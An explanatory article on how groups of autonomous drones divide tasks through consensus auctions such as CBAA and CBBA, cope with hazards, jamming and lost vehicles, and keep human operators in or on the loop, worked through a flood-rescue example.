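# How groups of autonomous vehicles share out work and plan under threat, and who supervises them

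## What a group of vehicles has to decide

A multi-robot system is a group of machines, such as drones, ground robots or boats, that work together on a job. In an autonomous group, the vehicles don't have individual pilots. They sense their surroundings, exchange radio messages and choose their own next actions, usually while one or a few people watch. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists disaster response, environmental monitoring, logistics and space exploration among the uses. A group covers more ground than one machine and can continue the mission after losing a member, but it has to decide which member does what, which roboticists call multi-robot task allocation.

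Suppose a river has flooded part of a city overnight and a fuel depot at the edge of the water is on fire. Nobody has a list of the people who need help. A rescue service sends eight drones. Six carry heat-sensing cameras, which can show a person on a dark roof, and two larger ones carry parcels such as life jackets. One operator follows them on a laptop from dry ground. Radio contact drops out behind tall buildings, and the group will probably lose a drone or two to the smoke before noon.

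Five decisions recur that morning. Someone or something has to divide the job into tasks ("search this block", "take a life jacket to that roof"), assign each task to a drone, and plan each drone's route. The group also has to judge which events count as threats and respond to them with a detour, a recall or a new division of the work.

Most methods link these decisions through a score for how valuable it is, net of cost, to have a given drone do a given task. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) defines the score as expected quality minus expected cost, U = Q − C, and sets it to zero if the robot cannot do the task or if the cost is at least as high as the quality. A drone with a fine camera and a long flight ahead (quality 20, cost 10) therefore scores 10, the same as a nearby drone with a poorer camera (quality 15, cost 5).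 Anything the score omits has no effect on the choice, so if the cost leaves out smoke, the group will send drones through it.

A group can also have more than one goal. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compare methods on the longest route any one robot flies, which roughly determines when the mission ends, and on the total distance all the robots fly. These goals can conflict. One drone searching a whole street may use the least battery overall, while four drones that each search a quarter of it finish sooner.

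Even the list of tasks is uncertain. Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, simulated disaster-relief missions in which a robot sent to search a site might find on arrival that it needed a second robot to clear debris. Their method gives the debris robot useful work near the sites that might need it, so that it can help quickly if called. This raised the expected value of the mission by up to 15% over methods that send spare robots to those sites from the start. The parcel drones over the flooded district face the same uncertainty as the debris robot, because nobody knows which roofs will need them until a camera drone has looked.

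### Eight versions of the allocation problem

Gerkey and Matarić sort allocation problems by three distinctions, and roboticists still use their abbreviations.

- **One task or several per robot (ST or MT).** A drone with a single parcel hook makes one delivery at a time. A drone that films a street while it relays its neighbours' radio messages does two tasks at once.
- **One robot or several per task (SR or MR).** One camera is enough to search a block, but fixing the position of a person in moving water may take two cameras at different angles.
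- **Assignment now or over time (IA or TA).** The group can send each drone to one block now, or draw up an ordered list of blocks for each drone for the whole morning.

Together these give eight classes.

| Class | Example over the flooded district | How hard it is to find the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Six camera drones, six blocks, one each | A fast exact method exists |
| ST-SR-TA | An ordered list of blocks for each drone | Strongly NP-hard |
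| ST-MR-IA | Pairs of drones for the sites that need two cameras | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | A morning's schedule of such pairs | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-SR-IA | Filming and relay duties, several to a drone | Equivalent to ST-MR-IA |
| MT-SR-TA | The same duties on a timetable | Equivalent to ST-MR-TA |
| MT-MR-IA | Each drone watches for smoke, people and rising water, and several drones share each watch | Strongly NP-hard |
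| MT-MR-TA | The same watches, some of them hourly | Strongly NP-hard |

For an NP-hard problem, no known method always finds the best answer in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Strongly" NP-hard means that this holds even when all the numbers in the problem are small. A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Twenty drones and twenty blocks allow more than two quintillion pairings, yet the 1955 Hungarian method finds the best one without trying them all. Its running time for m robots and n tasks grows in proportion to m × n². Gerkey and Matarić used it to match 300 robots to 300 tasks in under a second on a 700-megahertz processor, which is slow by today's standards.

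The shortcut works because each score in a one-off pairing is independent of the others. In an ordered list, a task's score depends on its place, since later tasks wait for earlier ones, and over a real district it also depends on where the drone is coming from. Lott and Honary used four robots and ten sites in their main trials, which allows about a billion different sets of ordered lists. Eight drones and twenty sites allow about 2 × 10²⁴. A computer can still solve small cases exactly, but with a few more roofs it can't find the best answer in the time that a rescue allows.

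Groups therefore settle for a good assignment rather than the best one. The simplest method is greedy, which means repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring pair of drone and task among those still unassigned. Suppose drone A scores 10 for the school and 9 for the hospital, while drone B scores 9 for the school and 1 for the hospital. The greedy method sends A to the school and B to the hospital, for a total of 11, while the reverse assignment scores 18. When all the pairing is done at once, the greedy total is always at least half of the best possible. If tasks turn up one at a time and busy drones can't be reassigned, the guarantee drops to a third, and no other method has a better one. These are worst cases, and Gerkey and Matarić cite anecdotal evidence that greedy choice does extremely well on ordinary robot problems. Most of the systems they analysed, including those that run auctions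 among the robots, turned out to be greedy.

Their scheme assumes that tasks are independent of one another, but in rescue work they seldom are. A parcel drone, for example, cannot deliver to a person until a camera drone has found them. In 2013 Korsah and colleagues extended the scheme in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*. As Aziz, Pal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, the extended version also distinguishes whether a robot's score for a task depends on nothing else, on the rest of its own list, or on other robots' lists. The parcel delivery is an example of the last kind, which is difficult for any method in which each drone plans its own list.

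### One planner or many

A central planner is one computer, on the ground or aboard one of the vehicles, that collects every vehicle's position, battery level and findings and sends back assignments. It can consider all the vehicles and tasks together, and it produces the better plans when the radio links work. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) puts central methods in its highest class of bandwidth use, because information from every vehicle has to reach the rest, sometimes through several relays. If the planning computer or the link to it fails, no vehicle gets a new task.

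In decentralised planning each drone decides what to do from its own sensors and whatever messages arrive, so losing any one drone doesn't stop the group. But the drones have to agree with one another, and that takes messages too. If a message goes missing, two drones may both claim the school while nobody claims the hospital. In Lott and Honary's simulations, a robot that missed the news of a finished site would keep the site on its list and fly there again. When the network breaks, a decentralised group wastes flights and leaves gaps in the search, while a centrally planned group may stop receiving orders altogether.

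The case for decentralising depends more on unreliable radio than on group size. Gerkey and Matarić advised that below roughly 200 robots a central calculation over broadcast scores was probably the better choice, since it runs faster and the extra messages hardly matter at that scale. That advice assumes the broadcasts arrive. Robot football teams have used a version with no central computer, in which every player broadcasts its score for every role and then runs the same calculation as its teammates, but if one broadcast is lost, two players can reach different answers.

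The label "decentralised" can also be misleading. *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026) reports that most methods for task lists that change during a mission still rely on a central coordinator to settle conflicts, or assume that every assignment reaches every robot at once. Lott and Honary's benchmark applies realistic losses to the allocation messages but not to the messages robots use to avoid collisions. Its results therefore show how well the methods divide work over a bad radio link, but not whether the drones would stay clear of each other over the same link.

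Many designs mix the two. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), a central planner sorts the tasks into clusters and assigns each robot a cluster, and the robot chooses its own tasks within it. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), drones that can still reach one another plan jointly, and a drone that has lost contact plans alone. This looks like the sensible default for the flooded district, because the operator's laptop can divide up the map before take-off and the drones can keep working if a tower block blocks their radio contact.

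### Hazards, interference and adversaries

A drone loses contact near the fuel depot. Heat may have destroyed it, a building may be blocking its signal, or somebody may be jamming the channel. These look the same from the laptop, but each calls for a different response.

Fire, wind and rising water are hazards, meaning they do not react to the drones. A planner can describe them with probabilities, such as the chance of losing a drone in a given stretch of smoke, and improve the estimates as reports come in. It then has to choose how much bad luck to allow for. Zhou and Tokekar (2021), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Planning in Uncertain and Adversarial Environments*, review the options, which range from planning for the average outcome to planning for the worst one. Between them is the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth.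 A plan with a good average outcome can do badly on this measure if it loses half the drones one time in ten.

Interference leaves the drone flying but takes away its radio or its position fix. Li and colleagues model a patch that blinds sensors as a circle to avoid. In their model, radio interference instead breaks the link between two drones when the first drone's distance to the source is no more than a constant times its distance to the second. If the constant is 2, a drone 100 metres from the source loses its link to every partner 50 metres or more away. The pair can restore the link by moving away from the source or by moving closer together, though moving closer together does not help against smoke. A drone whose satellite fix has drifted still receives messages, but it reports a stranded person on the wrong roof, so its neighbours have to check its position against their own.

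An adversary watches the group and adapts to it. In *Beyond Robustness*, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) distinguish disturbances that pursue a goal from those that do not, and note that a goal need not be hostile. For example, another agency's helicopter over the district has its own task and changes course because of the drones, but it is not trying to harm them. Average losses are a misleading basis for planning against an attacker, who picks the drone whose loss hurts the group most. Zhou and Tokekar report that the greedy method, which has solid guarantees when a team gathers information undisturbed, can do arbitrarily badly once someone disables some of the robots or their sensors. The remedy is to plan for the worst case in which a given number of drones is lost.

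The drawback of that remedy, as Prorok and colleagues point out, is that a plan built to withstand five attackers prescribes the same cautious actions when there are none. A rescue service that planned for every gust of wind as if it were an attack would search the district slowly. But if it planned for jamming as if it were weather, whoever ran the jammer could choose which streets went unsearched. Some disturbances fit no model prepared in advance, and the group can only adapt to them during the mission or learn from them afterwards.

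### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in such decisions by their position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for approval of each action. A person on the loop watches and can veto. A person out of the loop cannot intervene in time. A review written for NASA in 1965 already divided control systems into those with and those without a human in the loop, but the terms now appear mostly in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions count a weapon as fully autonomous even when a person is nominally on the loop, if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. The same test applies to a rescue drone, whose operator is out of the loop if there is no time to press the veto button.

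In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". DiNapoli uses adaptive cruise control to show that the label depends on where one draws the loop. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. A swarm of drones can likewise fit all three labels. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of human involvement, so an operator who approves every request unread is still "in the loop".

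Naming the decision first removes the ambiguity about where to draw the loop. The flooded district could run with a different setting for each decision:

- **Dodging obstacles: out of the loop.** A drone at 15 metres per second with a cable 30 metres ahead has two seconds, too few for a video image to reach the laptop and a command to come back.
- **Dividing the blocks and choosing routes: on the loop.** The drones do this themselves while the operator watches the map and overrules an assignment that looks wrong.
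- **Dropping a parcel near a person: in the loop.** A falling parcel can injure someone, and a wait of half a minute usually costs little.
- **Declaring a silent drone lost: on the loop.** The other drones take over its blocks unless the operator objects.
- **Declaring the silence an attack: in the loop.** That might ground the rescue helicopters as well.

DiNapoli's objection about quality still holds, because a list of settings cannot guarantee that the operator looks at the picture before approving the drop.

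The settings can also change during a mission. Karam and colleagues describe a framework called MICAH that adjusts the human share using indicators of the mission, the interaction, its complexity, the automation and the state of the human. Their example is a search and rescue by one piloted aircraft and several ground robots. A poor radio link can also change the settings without anyone deciding to. When a drone flies behind a tower block and loses its signal, the operator who was on the loop for its route is out of it until the signal returns. Somebody has to choose before take-off whether a parcel drone that loses contact while waiting for approval will hover until its battery runs low, fly home or make the drop unapproved.

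## Dividing tasks by bidding

Once a group has a list of tasks and a score for every pairing of a vehicle with a task, a short formula describes the allocation problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the score of vehicle i for task j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if vehicle i takes task j and 0 if it does not. The group has to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task j,

and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ L for every vehicle i.

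The aim is to maximise the total score of the chosen pairings. The condition on tasks allows at most one drone per roof, and the condition on vehicles allows at most L tasks per drone. Neither condition requires every roof to be assigned, so a roof stays empty if no drone has a positive score for it.

When L is 1, the Hungarian method solves this exactly, provided that one computer holds all the scores. That is hard to arrange over the flooded district, because each drone can calculate its own scores from its position and battery but has only second-hand information about the others. Bidding suits this situation. A drone bids by announcing its score for the task it is claiming, and the highest bidder gets the task.

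### An auction without an auctioneer

An ordinary auction needs an auctioneer to collect the bids. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes that role with the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA). In consensus, vehicles exchange messages until they all hold the same values, here the highest bid for each task.

In CBAA, each drone records the task it holds, if any, and keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard for each task. Every entry in the list starts at zero. The drones then alternate between two phases.

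In the bidding phase, a drone without a task claims the one with its highest score among those where it can beat the highest bid on the list, and writes its own bid into the list. In the consensus phase, it exchanges lists with its neighbours, the drones within radio range, and keeps the highest bid for each task. If another drone has bid higher on its task, it releases the task and bids again in the next round.

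Suppose drones A, B and C have these scores for three sites, and each can take one.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Drone B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Drone C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

In the first round, A bids 9 on site 1, B bids 8 on site 1, and C bids 6 on site 2. After the exchange, all three lists show 9 for site 1 and 6 for site 2, so B releases site 1. In the second round, B can bid only 8 on site 1 and 3 on site 2, which are both too low. No vehicle has bid on site 3, so B claims it with a bid of 2. The next exchange shows no conflict. A has site 1, C has site 2, and B has site 3, for a total of 17.

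The best assignment sends A to site 2, B to site 1 and C to site 3, for a total of 21. To reach it, A and C would each have to give up one point, and B would gain six. The messages give them no reason to switch, because A's bid of 9 shows how good A is at site 1 but not that A would do nearly as well somewhere else.

The drones don't all need to be in direct contact. Suppose a tower block separates A from B, and C relays between them. After the first exchange, C has A's bid of 9, but B has only the list C held before the exchange, which had no bid for site 1. B therefore keeps site 1 for another round, until C passes on the 9. The result is still 17, one round later. Each extra relay between two rivals can add another round. If the chain breaks, both may keep the site, a problem the next section covers.

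### Why bidding gets at least half

CBAA produces the same assignment as the greedy method, which always takes the highest-scoring pair still available. It therefore has the same guarantee of at least half the best possible total, and the three-drone example can show why the bound is one half.

In this example, the greedy method's earlier choices blocked every pairing in the best assignment. Sending A to site 1 (score 9) blocked both A at site 2 (8) and B at site 1 (8), and sending C to site 2 (6) blocked C at site 3 (5). A blocking pairing always scores at least as much as the one it blocks, because the greedy method would otherwise have picked the blocked one first. It can block at most two pairings of the best assignment, one that uses the same drone and one that uses the same site. The best total therefore cannot exceed twice the greedy total.

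In the school and hospital example, the greedy method scored 11 out of a possible 18, which is close to that limit. Most cases turn out better. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, reports that the bundle version scored over 90% of the best possible in simulations.

### Bidding on a whole route

A drone that bids on one site at a time can't plan several visits ahead. Choi and colleagues' second method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), lets each drone claim up to L tasks before it communicates with its neighbours. CBBA is still in use. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites that track nearby objects.

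Each vehicle now keeps four lists:

- the bundle, which holds its claimed tasks in the order in which it claimed them;
- the route, which holds the same tasks in the order in which it will visit them;
- the highest bid it has heard for each task;
- the vehicle that made each of those bids.

It also keeps timestamps so that it can tell newer reports from older ones. If C relays that A holds a site, but A has since reported giving it up, the later report counts.

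The bid on a task is now its marginal score, the amount it adds to the score of the whole route. Suppose a drone earns 12 points for checking a chapel 4 kilometres to its east and 7 points for checking a clinic 1 kilometre to its west, and loses a point for every kilometre it flies. On their own, the chapel is worth 8 points and the clinic 6, so the drone adds the chapel to its bundle first. It then tries the clinic in each possible place on the route. Visiting the clinic after the chapel lengthens the trip from 4 kilometres to 9, which leaves a marginal score of 2. Visiting it first lengthens the trip only to 6 kilometres, which leaves 5, so the drone bids 5 for the clinic. The bundle lists the chapel first because the drone added it first, although the route starts with the clinic.

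The order of the bundle matters when the drone loses a task. If a neighbour bids 9 for the chapel, the drone releases both the chapel and the clinic, because its bid of 5 for the clinic assumed it would also fly to the chapel. Without the chapel, the clinic is worth 6. If the drone kept its old bid, a neighbour bidding 5.5 could win the clinic, although the drone was the better choice. If the drone loses only the clinic, it keeps the chapel, because it bid 8 for the chapel before adding the clinic. In general, the drone releases the lost task and every task it claimed afterwards, then rebuilds its bundle, often with many of the same tasks at new bids. Some later methods are less drastic. In performance impact, which Lott and Honary describe, the robot drops only the lost task and recalculates the rest.

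A larger cap on the list doesn't necessarily give better routes. Lott and Honary tried caps of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 for a version of CBBA that works without synchronised rounds. A cap of 2 gave the best results for both the longest route and total travel. They chose this cap based on trials that mixed perfect radio with 25% message loss.

In the version that Johnson, Choi and colleagues describe in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*, bidding stops when no bid has changed for more than twice as many rounds as a message needs to cross the network. Drones far apart in the network seldom compete for the same tasks, so neighbours can settle many conflicts at the same time. A group that settled one task at a time would need roughly as many rounds as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of hops across the network, or about 800 rounds for 200 tasks and four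 hops.

### What the guarantee depends on

CBBA keeps the guarantee of half the best total if the scores have diminishing returns. This means that a task adds no more score to a longer task list than to a shorter one. In symbols, if b is a vehicle's bundle and k is any task added to the end of it, then

cᵢⱼ(b) ≥ cᵢⱼ(b followed by k).

The clinic satisfied this, with 6 on its own and 5 once the chapel was in the bundle.

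With diminishing returns, each bid in a drone's bundle is no higher than the one before it. The highest bid in the whole group is therefore the first entry in some drone's bundle, or ties with it. That bid is final, because no other drone can beat it and its owner cannot lose it by losing an earlier task. Once that task is assigned, the same argument applies to the next highest bid, and so on. The drones claim tasks in parallel, but they reach the same assignment as a single greedy planner picking one task at a time.

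Real groups don't always manage to follow that order. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization*, study drones that can share a site, where a second camera on the same block adds something, but less than the first. "Submodular" is the mathematical term for scores with diminishing returns. Each drone works from the confirmed claims that have reached it, and several may fix their choices at the same moment. A drone that hasn't heard about the first camera will score its own as if it were the only one there. Liu and colleagues prove the guarantee of one half only for drones that choose one after another with up-to-date information. For other cases they prove weaker bounds, which can be calculated from the record of a run to show how much outdated information may have lowered the total score. In their simulations the method still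 came close to a planner with complete information.

Curvature, written c, measures how quickly returns diminish. It is the largest share of stand-alone score that any pairing loses once all the others are in place. If adding the other cameras can cut a camera's value to 60% of its stand-alone score but no lower, c is 0.4. A greedy planner in this setting is guaranteed at least 1/(1 + c) of the best possible score, which is 71% in this example. The guarantee falls to one half when an extra drone may add nothing, and rises to 100% when the drones' contributions don't overlap.

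### Two roofs that are worth more together

Diminishing returns fail in an ordinary case. Two roofs stand 2 kilometres apart on an east–west road. Each is worth 10 points and, as before, each kilometre flown subtracts a point. Drone A is 8 kilometres west of the western roof, and drone B is 9 kilometres east of the eastern one. For A, the western roof is worth 2 points and the eastern roof, 10 kilometres away, is worth nothing on its own. But once A has decided to fly to the western roof, the eastern one is only 2 kilometres further and is worth 8. A's second bid is therefore higher than its first, and the same happens to B, starting with the eastern roof.

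So A bids 2 on the western roof and 8 on the eastern, while B bids 1 on the eastern and 8 on the western. Each drone loses the roof it claimed first, and so has to release the other one too. In the next round A can't bid, because it can't beat the 8 on the western roof and the eastern roof alone gives it no positive score. B can't bid for the same reason, with the roofs reversed. Both send out empty bundles, which clears the old claims, and the third round repeats the first. This cycle never ends, although sending A to both roofs would have scored 10.

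Johnson and colleagues give an example of this kind and point out that such cycles are hard to break. A cycle can involve any number of drones and tasks, and a group that escapes one may fall into another. A simple remedy is to score every site by its distance from the drone's starting point, as if there were no other stops. Then returns never increase and the bidding settles, but in the example each drone takes its nearer roof, for a total of 3.

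Their own remedy, bid warping, has each drone rank tasks by their true marginal score but never announce a bid higher than the lowest one already in its bundle. A still prefers to take both roofs and bids 2 on each. B bids 1 on each, so A wins both roofs, for the full 10.

With warped bids, the other drones no longer see how much a task is really worth to A. If drone D joins with battery left for one stop and a score of 3 at the eastern roof, its 3 beats A's warped bid of 2. A is left with the western roof and the total is 5, when A alone could have scored 10. The guarantee of one half still holds, but only for the scores that the announced bids imply, which can be far from the true ones. Johnson, Choi and colleagues proved in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* (2017) that the warped version settles whenever the scores don't involve chance, and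 that it has useful guarantees for some of the scores that break the condition.

Satellite engineers have taken up the method. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses warped bids because the scores come from a scheduling program that doesn't always give diminishing returns. The bidding must also settle quickly. The usual stopping test took so much computing that the satellites could not have finished bidding in time to plan their observations.

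Another answer is to bid on the two roofs as one item. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026), every robot first links each task to its nearest neighbour, which produces short chains of tasks. All the robots have the same map, so they get the same chains without sending a message. A robot then bids for all or part of a chain, and it can also take all or part of a chain from another robot. The bid is the distance to the near end of the chain, plus a penalty for cutting the chain if the robot wants only part of it, and the lowest bid wins. The two roofs would form one chain, A would bid 8 kilometres against B's 9, and the group would agree at once.

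In 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, this method's median result was about 97% of the best possible on total travel, against 81–84% for CBBA, and it needed no more rounds than CBBA. Part of that gap comes from the measure used, because the CBBA guarantee applies to maximising a total score and is much weaker when the aim is to minimise the distance the team flies. The tests used identical robots and perfect communication. The best plans for total travel also leave some robots idle, which can delay the end of a search.

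There are too many possible routes for robots to bid on all of them. With 50 tasks, there are 117,600 ordered lists of three and more than 11 billion of six. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (Dahlquist, Velhal and Nikolakopoulos, 2026) describes a method in which each robot does a rough search of these lists using straight-line distances, then runs a proper path planner only on the 1,500 most promising. A central coordinator picks the best combination of bids that don't overlap. With four robots and 50 tasks, the team did about 14–18% better than one whose robots bid only on their six nearest tasks. The gain came from giving a cluster of tasks to one robot instead of splitting it among several. Unlike CBBA, the method needs a central computer.

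### Tasks that need each other

Ordinary CBBA can't account for dependencies between tasks, such as when a parcel delivery has to wait for a camera drone's search. Whitten and colleagues added two bidding rules in 2011 to handle this.

For a one-way dependency such as the parcel, the rule is pessimistic, so the parcel drone may bid on the delivery only once some drone holds the search. If two tasks depend on each other, as when two cameras must together fix the position of a person in moving water, the rule is optimistic, because under the pessimistic rule each drone would wait for the other to go first. A drone may claim its half without a partner, and it counts the rounds in which the other half stays unclaimed. If the count passes a limit, the drone gives up the task and has one fewer attempt left. Once it has used up its attempts, it can bid only if another drone already holds the other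 half.

Somebody has to choose those limits. Limits that are too tight make drones abandon worthwhile joint tasks, and limits that are too loose prolong the bidding. The drones also have to exchange planned arrival times so that both cameras reach the water together. In simulated missions, the extended method beat plain CBBA, mostly when there were many tasks to choose from.

### Allocating without bids

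If every drone had all nine scores in the three-drone example, each could run the Hungarian method, arrive at the total of 21, and fly to its own site without bidding. Robot football teams have used this approach, called replicated matching, which needs more computing but fewer messages. Lott and Honary tested a version for task lists, in which each robot makes enough copies of every robot to cover all the sites, matches copies to sites, and then puts its own sites in order. With perfect radio and ten sites, it needed a median of 4.88 milliseconds of computing before the team settled on a plan, against 1.3 seconds for a method that evolves whole team plans over many generations. In that test, the longest route any robot had to travel was shortest under these two methods. With replicated matching, the robots still have to broadcast where they are and which sites they have finished.

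Drones working from different data can reach different answers, as the football players could. Suppose B has an old position for A that is closer to site 1, and so gives A a score of 14 there instead of 9. B's best plan now has A at site 1 and B at site 2 or 3. A and C have the right numbers, so they fly to sites 2 and 3, and nobody goes to site 1. In CBAA this error would do no harm, because A computes its own score and B only has to compare two bids. Choi and colleagues therefore based their method on agreement about bids rather than about the underlying data.

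Some designs accept the risk and have robots exchange no messages. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot tracks the others with its own sensors, estimates their distances to the tasks and runs the whole auction itself, using the same fixed rule as the others. To keep small tracking errors from flipping its choice, it takes a majority vote of its own auction results and changes task only every 20 time steps.

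A simpler alternative, response thresholds, comes from biologists' models of how ants and other insects divide their labour. Each task gives off a stimulus, which might grow with urgency or closeness, and a robot starts on the task when the stimulus passes the robot's threshold. Nothing matches robots to tasks, so in the example A and B would both set off for site 1. *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026) describes a swarm that doesn't even have a list of tasks, where a robot joins in when a large enough share of its neighbours already has.

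*A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* (Kalra and Martinoli, 2006) compared the two approaches in a simulated square 100 units wide. Twenty events were waiting at any time, and a new one appeared whenever a robot dealt with one. In the threshold version, a robot went to its nearest event if the event was closer than the expected distance between robots. In the auction version, free robots bid their distances to events. When positions were accurate, the auctions always dealt with more events and used less travel, but they required messages that grew with the number of robots times the number of events, while the threshold version required none.

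The auctions' advantage shrank as the robots' estimates of their positions got worse. Once the typical error passed about 8 units, both versions dealt with the same number of events, although the auctions still reduced travel when there were at least as many robots as events. Short radio range mattered less. With 40 robots, auctions with a range of 10 to 15 units dealt with as many events as auctions with unlimited range, because robots competing for an event are usually close to it and so to one another. With no radio, each robot was the only bidder in its own auction and went to its nearest event, as the threshold robots did.

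## Reassigning work when messages or vehicles are lost

If drone A, which won site 1 in the three-drone auction with a bid of 9, falls into the river, its 9 remains the highest bid on every list. B can offer only 8, so it never gets the site. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) explain in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that a vehicle running CBBA drops a task only when another vehicle outbids it or when it discards its plan and starts again. Neither happens when a drone is wrecked, so the others have to notice that it has gone, cancel its claims and bid again.

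### Noticing that a drone has gone

Lost vehicles are usually detected through heartbeats, short status messages that each vehicle sends at regular intervals. In *Resilient Coverage* (2019), a central controller treats a robot as failed if no heartbeat arrives within a set time. It then moves nearby robots to cover the gap, and sends spares if that isn't enough. *CARE* (2019) describes a method without a central controller, in which nearby robots divide up the tasks again when one of them stops responding.

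Somebody has to choose how long a drone waits before treating a silent neighbour as lost. Suppose each drone sends a heartbeat every second and a quarter of the messages fail at random. If a neighbour gives up after five missed heartbeats, it will wrongly write off a working drone about ten times in four hours. Waiting for ten missed heartbeats reduces this to about one false alarm per hundred four-hour missions, but every real loss takes five seconds longer to notice. Failures over the flooded district aren't random, though, because a drone behind a tower block may lose every message for a minute. Either limit would then give a false alarm.

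A claim can also have a built-in time limit. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) gives each claim a strength that halves at fixed intervals unless the drone that holds it renews it. Drones pass these claims on to their neighbours, and ignore a claim after seven halvings, when less than 1% of its strength is left. A dead drone's claims therefore disappear from every drone's list within a known time, however poor the radio link is.

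Horaira tested fading claims in simulations of drones that had to form a picture, as in a light show, without knowing how many were still flying. After half the swarm vanished without warning, the survivors restored the picture in 96–100% of runs at normal difficulty. A CBBA-style auction with the same fading claims was at least as reliable and repaired the picture faster, so the fading claims seem to matter more than how the drones choose tasks.

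A drone can also fail while still sending heartbeats, for example if a damaged propeller leaves it barely moving. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, compare each robot's progress on its task with a running prediction. After several mismatches in a row, their system labels the robot "suspect" and the planner prefers healthy substitutes. If the mismatches continue, the system labels it a "fault" and it can no longer receive critical tasks.

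Waiting for several mismatches reduces false alarms. If the errors are independent, a check that wrongly flags a healthy robot 5% of the time would do so three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts. In simulations with four robots, the method caught a noisy sensor after 1.1 seconds and a speed error after 0.8 seconds. Its accuracy was much lower for small faults, falling from 96% for a speed error of 4% to 20% for one of 2.4%.

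When a robot's messages stop, the prediction becomes steadily less certain, and past a set limit the method declares no new faults. This avoids declaring a robot faulty when it has only lost its radio link. But a crashed drone would also keep its tasks, so the group would still need a heartbeat signal or task claims that fade over time to free them.

### Replacing a working drone or waiting for a dead one

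Suppose vehicle A stops sending messages on its way to site 1, while C holds site 2 with a score of 6 and B holds site 3 with a score of 2. If B and C cancel A's claim and bid again, B moves to site 1, where it scores 8. Whether that helps depends on what happened to A.

| | A has crashed | A is still working |
|---|---|---|
| B takes over site 1 | Total 14 | Total 15, and nobody visits site 3 |
| B stays with site 3 | Total 8, and nobody visits site 1 | Total 17 |

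Taking over gains 6 points if A has crashed and loses 2 if it hasn't. It is worth doing if the chance of a crash is above one in four, or slightly higher if we count the battery B would waste. The best time limit therefore depends on the task. Searching a roof twice wastes a few minutes of flight, so a short limit makes sense. A group with only one life jacket left should wait longer before sending it to a roof that another drone may already have supplied.

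In a simulation in *Message Expiration-Based Distributed Multi-Robot Task Management* (2022), robot A goes to fetch an object and moves out of radio range of robot B. At time step 401, A's last report expires, and B records A as idle although A is still working. B marks the entry as its own assumption, not as a report from A.

Robots that meet to exchange data can be left waiting for a partner that has failed. In *Multi-Robot Data Gathering Under Buffer Constraints and Intermittent Communication* (2017), robots carry data to agreed meeting points and hand it to relay robots. A robot that breaks down but can still transmit cancels its meetings so that its partners don't wait indefinitely. If a robot has arranged to meet only one relay and that relay fails without warning, the robot may have to wait until it meets another by chance. A robot that recovers rejoins as a new member, and a drone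 that reappears from behind a tower block could follow the same simple rule.

Once the group has freed a lost drone's tasks, it has to decide how many of the remaining assignments to reset. Ordinary CBBA resets every assignment to fit in new tasks. The thesis *Decentralized task allocation for dynamic, time-sensitive tasks* proposes resetting only some, starting with those that have the lowest bids. Resetting more tasks improves coordination but takes longer.

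The handover takes time even when a drone reports its own failure. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight small drones searching 64 sectors for one person. A drone with a failing battery released its sectors immediately, and the others bid for them based on distance.

| | No failures | One drone fails | Two drones fail |
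|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reassign sectors | – | 13.1 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Average length of the search | 223 seconds | 307 seconds | 382 seconds |
| Runs in which the drones found the person | 99% | 97% | 93% |

The reassignment times varied widely between runs. A real group would probably be slower, because these times leave out the time needed to notice a silent failure and because a single central program settled the auctions.

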